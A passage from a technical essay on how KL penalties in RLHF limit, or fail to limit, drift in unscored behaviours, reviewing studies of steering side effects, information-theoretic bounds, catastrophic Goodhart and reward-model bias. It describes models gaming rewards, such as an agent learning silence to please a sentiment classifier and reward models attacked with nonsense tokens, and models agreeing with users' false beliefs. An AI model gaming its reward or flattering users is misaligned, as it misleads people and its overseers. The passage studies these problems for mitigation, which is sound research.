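Suppose health prompts are absent from training. In the reference model, suppose 10% of replies to them are warm, and 24% of those warm replies encourage dependence. If θ = 1.65 also applies to health prompts, 37% of replies to them become warm, and 42% of the warm replies encourage dependence. The KL measured in training is still 0.33 nats, because it comes entirely from hobby prompts.

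Other prompts get some indirect protection because they share θ, so a penalty that holds θ down on hobby prompts also holds it down on health prompts. In the forgetting study that Lambert describes, KL on the new task predicted losses on old ones, which suggests that this protection works reasonably well for abilities. How well it works for a particular prompt should depend on how similar the model's representation of that prompt is to its representations of the training prompts.

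Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this dependence. They recorded the hidden activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text) for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, before and after narrow fine-tuning. They then approximated the changes on the test prompts using only the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the approximated and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed more similarly to them. The experiments had no KL penalty, so they don't measure how well one would limit this spread.

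A developer can also apply the penalty to the prompts that need protection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a question would alter its own answers. A preliminary run added a KL penalty on 1% of the training samples, computed on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model learned the new task while its behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged. The task was very different from ordinary conversation, which probably made it easier to learn one without changing the other. When the unwanted trait is closer to the trained one, a stronger penalty may do more harm to the trained task. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reduced a harmful trait this way, but task accuracy fell.

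### Creature words in ChatGPT

In one production case, a habit spread to prompts where nobody had rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and nerdy, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for following that instruction. The reward unintentionally favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them.

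The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so the word was roughly 80 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the instruction during training, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it. A shared shift in log-odds would produce this result, because adding the same amount to the log-odds of two rare events multiplies both rates by about the same factor, even if the rates started far apart.

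Creature words affected the reward on the Nerdy prompts, so this case is evidence only about spread between prompts, not about the conditional rate at equal reward. Shared parameters aren't the only way the words could have spread. OpenAI says it also reused model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of the data for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The comparison made during training is therefore better evidence about shared parameters than the later rise in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty, so it isn't evidence of how much one would have helped.

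### Steering 67 behaviours

Researchers can find out which behaviours are linked inside a model by changing one directly and watching the others. Activation steering changes a behaviour without training the model. A researcher collects prompts that bring out the behaviour and matching prompts that suppress it, takes the average difference in hidden activations between the two sets, and adds that difference to the activations while the model generates text.

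Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours included empathy, humour, concision and refusal, but not encouraging dependence. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of them, respectively. For each of these, they steered at five strengths on 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests to emotional complaints, and sampled four replies each time. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They measured the size of each side effect as the slope of the score against steering strength.

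Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on about 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the tested pairs. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest exceeded one point. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so an arbitrary disturbance of the activations would probably not have had the same effect.

Many of the effects followed one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variance. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more examples and initiative, or more terse. When the same judge scored replies from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. The links that steering revealed therefore look more like the result of shared parameters than of correlation in the reference model, since they were not simply between behaviours that usually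 appear together in the models' ordinary replies.

The effects were often asymmetric, which is further evidence for this. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Correlation alone would not produce opposite signs at the exact optimum under a weak reward, where the change in an unscored attribute is its covariance with the reward divided by β. Covariance is symmetric, so if rewarding thoroughness increased disclosure, rewarding disclosure would also increase thoroughness.

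Asymmetry also makes side effects harder to predict by comparing two steering directions, since any similarity measure has the same value whichever direction comes first. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. Ong and colleagues instead trained two simple linear models on ordinary, unsteered replies. One estimated how a change at the steered layer would alter activations several layers later, and the other detected each behaviour from those later activations.

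Among the tenth of side effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain similarity did nearly as well, getting 66% to 75% of its own top tenth right, and the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance in any one model. Predicting the size of an effect was harder, and the method did worse than an average of how much the behaviour usually moved under other steering.

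These results establish that changing one behaviour inside a model often changes others in ways that don't show in its ordinary replies, but not how much reward training would change them. Steering adds a fixed vector at one layer and leaves the weights alone. Reward training can change every layer, in a direction set by the reward, so it might raise warmth in a way that steering misses, with smaller or larger side effects. Steering also has no KL penalty, and Ong and colleagues limited its strength only by checking that replies stayed fluent and weren't repetitive. Their scores come from a language model. When one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing those scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the team's own standard on only four, although empathy was one of them.

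Links found by steering may also not survive training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mapped how pairs of traits combine in open models and found that some traits cancel each other out, while traits the model already shows by default stay stable. It leaves open whether these patterns hold after fine-tuning. If training changes the links, measurements on the reference model may predict the first training steps well but the final model poorly.

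### Persona vectors during fine-tuning

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait such as malice or flattery. Researchers can also use it to measure how far training moves a model's activations in that direction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds its vectors with a method from Chen and colleagues, compared two supervised fine-tuning datasets, one of responses in an evil character and one of incorrect advice. As one would expect, the evil-character data pushed activations further along the "evil" vector, and the model trained on it expressed the trait more strongly. However, the comparison covers only one trait, and one of the two datasets expressed it openly.

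*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used one fixed model to read the responses of several trained models and measured how far they had shifted from the starting model's along seven trait directions. After online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own samples, the responses stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting model's on all seven. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written advice moved them much further, by 2.4 standard deviations towards impolite, 2.1 towards apathetic and 1.5 towards evil.

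That is evidence that training on reward doesn't always shift every trait by a large amount. But the comparison changes the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much of the stability a KL penalty would explain. The paper also cautions that its trait directions are working measurements, not independent psychological assessments. A shift of 0.3 on a broad trait could still include a real change in a narrower one, such as encouraging dependence, which none of the seven directions measures.

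## How far an unscored attribute can move within a KL budget

The shared-parameter example depended on an assumed link between warmth and dependence. The KL divergence also sets a limit that needs no such assumption. Let $q$ be the rate of a yes/no attribute in the reference model and $p$ its rate in the trained model. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

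where KL is the total for a whole response, in nats. A total of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, and 0.5 nats allows 50. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality rules out nothing. It holds for any reward and any training method.

A sharper limit comes from the chain rule, because the KL of the attribute alone can't exceed the total:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \mathrm{KL}.$$

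Pinsker's inequality replaces the left side with the simpler but smaller quantity $2(p-q)^2$. The two nearly agree for common attributes, but for rare ones the true cost is much higher:

| Change in rate | KL cost (nats) | Pinsker's minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| One in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 1.96 |

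The KL divergence needed to raise a rare behaviour to a given frequency grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the behaviour is ten times rarer in the reference model, reaching 10% takes another 0.23 nats. About one nat is therefore enough to raise a behaviour from one in a million responses to one in ten.

These are worst cases, and training on a reward that ignores the attribute usually moves it much less. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the exact optimum had a KL of 0.39 nats and raised dependence from 5.2% to 8.65%. A model that used all 0.39 nats to encourage dependence could reach about 34%.

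The gap has a simple explanation when β is large. The exact optimum then has a KL of about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$, and the attribute moves by about its covariance with the reward divided by β. Combining the two gives

$$\text{change in rate} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the attribute and the reward in the reference model. With $\rho = 1$ and $q = 50\%$, this equals Pinsker's limit. In the example $\rho$ is only 0.18 and dependence is rare, so at β = 2 the formula predicts a rise of about 1 point, where Pinsker's inequality allows 12. Shared parameters can use up more of the allowance, because they can change the attribute by more than its correlation with the reward would.

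### KL totals in real training runs

Most reported KL totals are well above 2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, set targets of 6 and 10 nats for short continuations. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) tests a less noisy estimator of the penalty during RLHF and gives separate results for models with a KL below 5.

Longer chatbot replies can build up far more KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and report that the KL was typically below 100. Even a KL of 100 would have lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. On their scale, a 0.1-point lead means the reward model predicts that people will prefer a response 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.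 They thought the penalty probably had little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. The paper's explanation is that near the starting model, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the step, while the KL changes with its square. It concludes that most of the training stayed in this region of small changes. But small changes at each token can add up to a large change in the whole response. At 0.02 nats per token, a reply of 100 tokens reaches 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the frequency of an attribute can change. That doesn't show that a particular attribute moved, since the KL may come from format, tone, length or subject matter.

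Training code may also apply a smaller penalty than the exact KL. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the common practice of capping the log-ratio between the trained and reference models on each sampled response, which keeps a few extreme samples from destabilising training. The cap matters most for rare behaviours. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a million to 10%, its log-ratio is 11.5, and a cap of 5 reduces the penalty for the change to less than half its true value.

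### A reference model that predicts a trusted person

A tight KL limit keeps the trained model near the reference model, but a developer may care more about keeping it near the people the reference model learned to imitate. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be close to the reference model and still arbitrarily far from those people.

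Suppose a trusted counsellor never encourages dependence, and a reference model trained to predict the counsellor's replies gives replies that do a probability of 1%. That error adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence that imitation training minimises, because the training mainly penalises giving low probability to things the counsellor does say. Reinforcement learning can then raise the rate to 10% with a KL of 0.14 nats from the reference model. The KL from the counsellor would be infinite, since the counsellor gives these replies zero probability.

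Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor will always leave probability of this kind in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that mixes all computable predictors and halves each one's weight for every extra bit of program length. For every program in the mixture, another behaves identically until an event that has never happened before, such as the clock reaching a particular time step, and then switches to pursuing high reward. Both programs fit past data equally well.

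The switching program is Δ bits longer because it must also describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward. Switching programs therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture's weight. This means a trained model can make the same switch with a KL of at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats), however long it then continues. More training data increases Δ very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event still to occur for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

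No real system runs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Mixtral was also the reference model. The researchers had trouble with an ordinary KL penalty, which either became negligible once the agent found a good strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all, so they built in a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

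With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once both speakers had been silent for a while. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all its budget on the same strategy, which worked part of the time. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

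A limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens under the same total KL limit didn't make the silences rarer, and at 20 nats it made them more frequent. A low KL per token therefore gives little reassurance when continuing a behaviour adds little KL.

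Silence affected the reward through the student's reply, so the experiment shows how little a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats restrains a rewarded change, but it doesn't show how an unscored attribute drifts. The way the KL was distributed over the conversation probably carries over to unscored attributes, though. If a chatbot turns possessive in its first message, most of the KL may come from that message, because the reference model will tend to continue the tone already set.

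As a remedy, the paper proposes a pessimistic reference, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns it, rather than the average. If one plausible model of the counsellor assigns dependence-encouraging replies zero probability, so does the pessimistic reference, and any trained model with finite KL from it must avoid them. As long as the plausible set includes the correct model, the pessimistic probability never exceeds the counsellor's own, so a KL limit measured from the pessimistic reference is at least as strict as one measured from the counsellor.

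When the plausible models disagree, the lowest probabilities sum to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. It should need help less often over time. But nobody has a practical way to compute such a reference, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They also expect it could limit a very capable system.

An ordinary KL penalty can at best hold an unscored attribute at the reference model's rate, including whatever part of that rate comes from poor prediction. The proposed pessimistic reference would reduce that part.

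### Rewards that are cheap to raise

A small KL limits how much the frequency of any attribute can change, but it doesn't always limit how much the average reward can rise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a response's reward as its true quality plus an error. How much reward a model can gain for a given KL depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the reference model's responses. The reward has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a high score falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail otherwise.

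Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a heavy tail. Raising the share of responses with rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share above one million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, raising either share to the same level would increase the average by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

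The theorem generalises the heavy-tailed case. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some model reaches an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality has a light tail and the error a heavy one, such a model can get very high reward with responses no better, on average, than the reference model's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

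The result is much better when the tails are light and the error is independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the exact optimum's average quality grows without limit as β shrinks. Independence is a demanding condition, though. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it varies widely among middling responses and is zero for the rest. Selecting for extreme reward then yields middling responses with large errors.

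Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring inputs found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by roughly 0.02. They couldn't search every text, and light-tailed scores don't show that the errors are independent of quality.

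An extension by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaces the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large ratios between the two models' probabilities more heavily. In the $1/t^3$ example, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats at the lower threshold and 18.4 at the higher one, so the penalty rises for more extreme responses instead of falling. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy tails.

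They also note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the trained model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it mostly levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained a model to attack a reward model with nonsense token sequences, where the reward was heavy-tailed without any transformation.

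### What this implies for unscored attributes

Neither study of heavy tails measured an unscored attribute, so what follows is inferred from their mathematics. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of encouraging dependence can change by at most 1.2 percentage points at 0.0003 nats. The real change would be far smaller, because the construction alters only 1 response in 100,000. A few responses can dominate the average reward because a reward can be arbitrarily large, but each response counts at most once toward a rate. Catastrophic Goodhart could therefore produce rare, extreme responses while leaving the chatbot's ordinary habits almost unchanged, which makes it a poor explanation for a habit that spreads through many conversations.

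A widespread habit needs only an ordinary amount of KL, well within the range of reported training runs. The penalty is also a weak deterrent. At Bai and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001, raising the share of replies that encourage dependence from 1% to 10% adds a penalty of only 0.00014 reward points. If the reward model gave those replies a hidden bonus of just 0.0024 points, the exact optimum would make that change. That bonus corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.06% for the dependence-encouraging reply, a difference from 50% that no realistic audit would find. Training would probably stop long before reaching that optimum, but then the early stop would limit the drift and the penalty would do little.

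Hidden scoring may also grow as training changes the model. Tang and colleagues show that the reward model's average error on the trained model's responses is at most its typical error on its own training data times a factor that grows as the two sets of responses diverge. If the reward model learned from the reference model's responses, the factor is 1.3 when training raises a behaviour from 1% to 10% of responses, and 5 when it reaches 50%. The error may grow less than this, but a reward model that was neutral about dependence at the start may not stay neutral.

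Even a KL coefficient of 0.001 removes any incentive to change an attribute for its own sake if it has no effect on the reward. But a penalty that small does little to prevent changes caused by a slight error in the reward or a side effect of shared parameters.

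## Agreement with false beliefs: a covariance that predicts drift

Raters can introduce a slight error into the reward without noticing. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One reply confirms the mistake and another corrects it. If raters prefer the first even slightly, the reward model learns to score confirmation higher. Researchers use the term sycophancy for endorsing a user's mistaken belief, and Shapira and colleagues built their analysis of RLHF around it.

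Their theorem is the covariance formula from the worked example. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, but in the formulas below β is the coefficient itself. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreeing with a mistake, the change in rate is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$. Here $p$ is the share of the reference model's replies to a given prompt that agree, $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ of the agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the average weight of the correcting replies, and $Z$ is the average weight of all replies. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

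The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never agrees, so the rate of agreement barely changes in those cases. Suppose training doubles the odds of agreement. A 50% rate rises to 67%, but a 1% rate rises only to 2%, because there are few agreeing replies to favour. A 99% rate rises only to 99.5%, because there are few correcting replies to take probability from. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that knows the answer and doesn't waver when the user suggests another has almost no sycophancy to amplify. The theory therefore predicts that drift will be largest on questions where the reference model is undecided.

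A small β can still make a rare behaviour common, as with dependence. If every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one by the same margin, that margin must be 2.3 points to raise agreement from 1% to 50% at β = 0.5, but only 0.46 points at β = 0.1.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward model learns how to score agreement relative to correction by training on pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. They measure rater bias as the average over mixed pairs of the log-odds $\log(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply.

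The reward model's loss pushes the difference between two scores towards the log-odds of the raters' preference. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies therefore equals the rater bias. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is 0.41 points.

The table shows how often the exact optimum agrees with the user if the reference model does so 20% of the time and raters have the same preference in every mixed pair.

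| Raters prefer the agreeing reply | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| 60% of the time | 23% | 36% | 94% |
| 75% of the time | 30% | 69% | over 99.9% |

A bias of 52 to 48 would be hard to detect in a few hundred comparisons, but at β = 0.1 it nearly doubles the rate of agreement.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs, the reward model can score it lower on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat the correcting ones 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the heavy losses pull the average log-odds down to about −0.1, so agreement gets the lower average reward. Very weak training on this reward makes the language model less sycophantic. Stronger training reverses the direction, as in the earlier example of rare, extreme rewards, here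 because it removes the absurd replies. The optimum agrees more often than the reference model for any β below about 10.

Raters' choices may also be impossible to fit with any set of scores, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses where the rater bias is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that if the true and predicted preferences on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap can fall at most 0.22 below the rater bias. With an error of that size, a consistent 60–40 preference for agreement would still produce a positive reward gap.

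Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and others as evidence that raters do lean this way. It found that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, and that using separate raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

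### Measured gaps and best-of-N

To measure the reward gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggest an answer, as in the muscle example. Others challenge the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. They scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

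On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score than those that corrected the false belief. On the rest, the corrections scored higher. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged the first answer.

Some of the measured gap may not come from agreement. An instruction to support the user also tends to produce an encouraging tone and fewer hedges, which a reward model may reward in themselves, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. A positive gap also doesn't always mean that the reward model favoured an error. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the sample prompts is a question about the model's favourite colour.

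They then tested whether the gap predicts drift. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, and ran best-of-N on a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the share of selected responses that agreed with the user rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap prompts.

Part of this result follows from the experimental design, because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the responses. The result is still informative because a gap measured on one model's instructed responses predicted the direction of drift in another model's ordinary responses. A developer could therefore check a reward model for this problem before using it in training.

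Best-of-N, like KL-regularised training, only reweights the reference model's responses. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance formula for it, in which the weight depends on a response's rank instead of its score. Best-of-N is therefore good evidence about the reward. It also doesn't change the language model's parameters, so parameter sharing can't have caused the drift.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a KL penalty in training. It has no β and no training run that could stop short of the optimum. Its optimization pressure is also mild compared with reported runs. With N = 16, best-of-N moves at most about 1.8 nats from the reference model, and it can raise the rate of a behaviour from 1% to at most 15%, the chance that at least one of 16 samples shows it.

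The only evidence from actual reinforcement learning is a comparison with one public checkpoint, trained from the same Llama 3 model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The checkpoint agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from. Shapira and colleagues don't report its KL coefficient or the reward model used to train it. The checkpoint's name suggests a variant of PPO that rewards segments of a response separately, like the method in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

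The checkpoint's drift is also harder to explain than the best-of-N result. Its rate of agreement rose over all prompts together, although the three reward models scored correction higher on most of them. The theorem permits this, since prompts count for more when the reward gap is large and the reference model gives agreement and correction similar probabilities. But the reward model used in training may have favoured agreement more strongly than the three in the study. Shared parameters could also have spread agreement from prompts where it was rewarded to those where it wasn't. One checkpoint isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Several PPO runs from one starting model, with a known reward model and different values of β, would test the formula much better.

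### A penalty on agreement

If the reward model overpays for agreement, a developer can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues ask for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, measured by KL divergence, among all those that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the reference model does. The solution is ordinary RLHF with $\lambda$ points deducted from every agreeing reply to a prompt that contains a false belief, where

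$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the deduction multiplies them by $m_0/m_1$, so the two cancel. If training would lower agreement anyway, the deduction is zero and the model keeps the improvement.

The same formula applies to the warmth example. At β = 0.5, the average weights were 5.91 for responses that encourage dependence and 3.43 for the rest, which gives a deduction of 0.27 points. With this deduction, the overall rate of dependence stays at 5.2% instead of rising to 8.65%, and the share of warm responses drops only from 83.1% to 82.6%. The rate of dependence among warm responses falls from 10% to 6%, whereas a KL penalty alone would leave it at 10%.

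Computing a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work on new prompts, so the paper also derives a single value shared by all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps only the average rate of agreement steady, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, and training will favour any agreement the detector misses. In the table's case where raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and the reference model agrees in 20% of replies, the right deduction is 0.41 points. If the detector misses one in five agreeing replies, perhaps because they endorse the mistake only by implication, the optimum at β = 0.5 agrees 24% of the time. At β = 0.1 it agrees 76% of the time, and the detector misses almost all of that agreement.

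Nobody has tested the closed-form deduction in a full training run, and Shapira and colleagues describe their treatment of it as theoretical. The nearest experiment is an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. They then asked a language model to comment on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and measured how far its praise followed the user's opinion. Under best-of-N with up to 32 samples, the praise followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew with the original reward, and less closely with the corrected one.

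That supports the idea of a deduction, but they set its size by a rule of thumb, so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. They also used only best-of-N, which gives a model little chance to find answers that fool the classifier.

Another option is to change the reward altogether. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question, using a method designed to reward honest reporting. In four experiments on a single dataset, this reduced sycophancy about as much as rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only the model's predictions of the group's answers worked nearly as well, but the paper doesn't explain why.

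### Hidden scoring and correlation

The reward model favored agreement with false beliefs on 30 to 40% of prompts, although nobody designing these models intended to reward it. Agreement was therefore a scored attribute, even though it looked unscored to the designers, so the drift isn't evidence against the anchoring argument.

We can't tell from the covariance why agreeing replies score higher. The reward model may give a bonus for agreement itself, or it may reward an encouraging tone that agreeing replies tend to have. In the second case, agreement rises because it is correlated with that tone in the reference model, as happened with dependence in the warmth example. Either effect can occur without the other. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that an attribute raters didn't favour rose to nearly 100% of responses under PPO with a KL penalty when it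 was correlated with higher quality. Best-of-N didn't raise the attribute once that correlation was gone.

A KL penalty fixes neither problem. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 in the 60–40 case cuts agreement from 94% to 36%, but it also shrinks every improvement the developer wanted, and no finite β returns agreement to 20%. This gives some support to the entanglement argument, but only to the part about correlation. The best-of-N experiment provides no evidence about shared parameters.

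Separating a bonus for agreement from a bonus for tone requires pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* approximates such pairs by having a language model rewrite a response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions show the rewriter's habits. People and reward models judged about 100 pairs for each of five features. The four reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs.

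Slight preferences in the training data may be enough to produce such habits. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. Hidden scoring therefore looks common, at least for matters of style. But because the four models share training data, they are closer to one independent case than four.

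Sycophancy was an exception. The reward models favoured the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, so they hadn't exaggerated the raters' preference for it. That fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which the gap begins with the raters. But the agreeable versions in this study flattered users and echoed their opinions, whereas Shapira and colleagues looked at factual mistakes.

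Correcting hidden scoring works better for some features than others. When the researchers trained the reward models further on examples that marked jargon, length and vagueness as worse, treating all three together, the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate. The same treatment for sycophancy was applied to reward models that already favored it less often than humans did, and it moved them further from the human rate. Their disagreement with human judges rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though with so few pairs this could be chance.

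Developers also have to know which features to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them on altered responses. It identified six suspect patterns in how one 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 50 pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) works from a list of known attributes, including sycophancy, and edits the reward model to depend on them less without retraining it.

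Shapira and colleagues suggest avoiding raters' biases by replacing human comparisons with explicit rules or supervision by other models. But when *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested three commercial language models as judges of the same pairs, the models chose the more sycophantic response 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. By the rater-bias formula, an 80% preference in every mixed pair corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4 points. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could end up with a much larger reward gap than the one they were trying to remove.

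## RLHF runs with different KL coefficients: diversity and length

Testing the KL penalty itself requires reinforcement learning runs that differ only in the KL coefficient. The best-known such runs with reward models date from 2022 and 2023 and used much smaller models than today's. Many developers have since changed the penalty or dropped it.

### Variety among summaries

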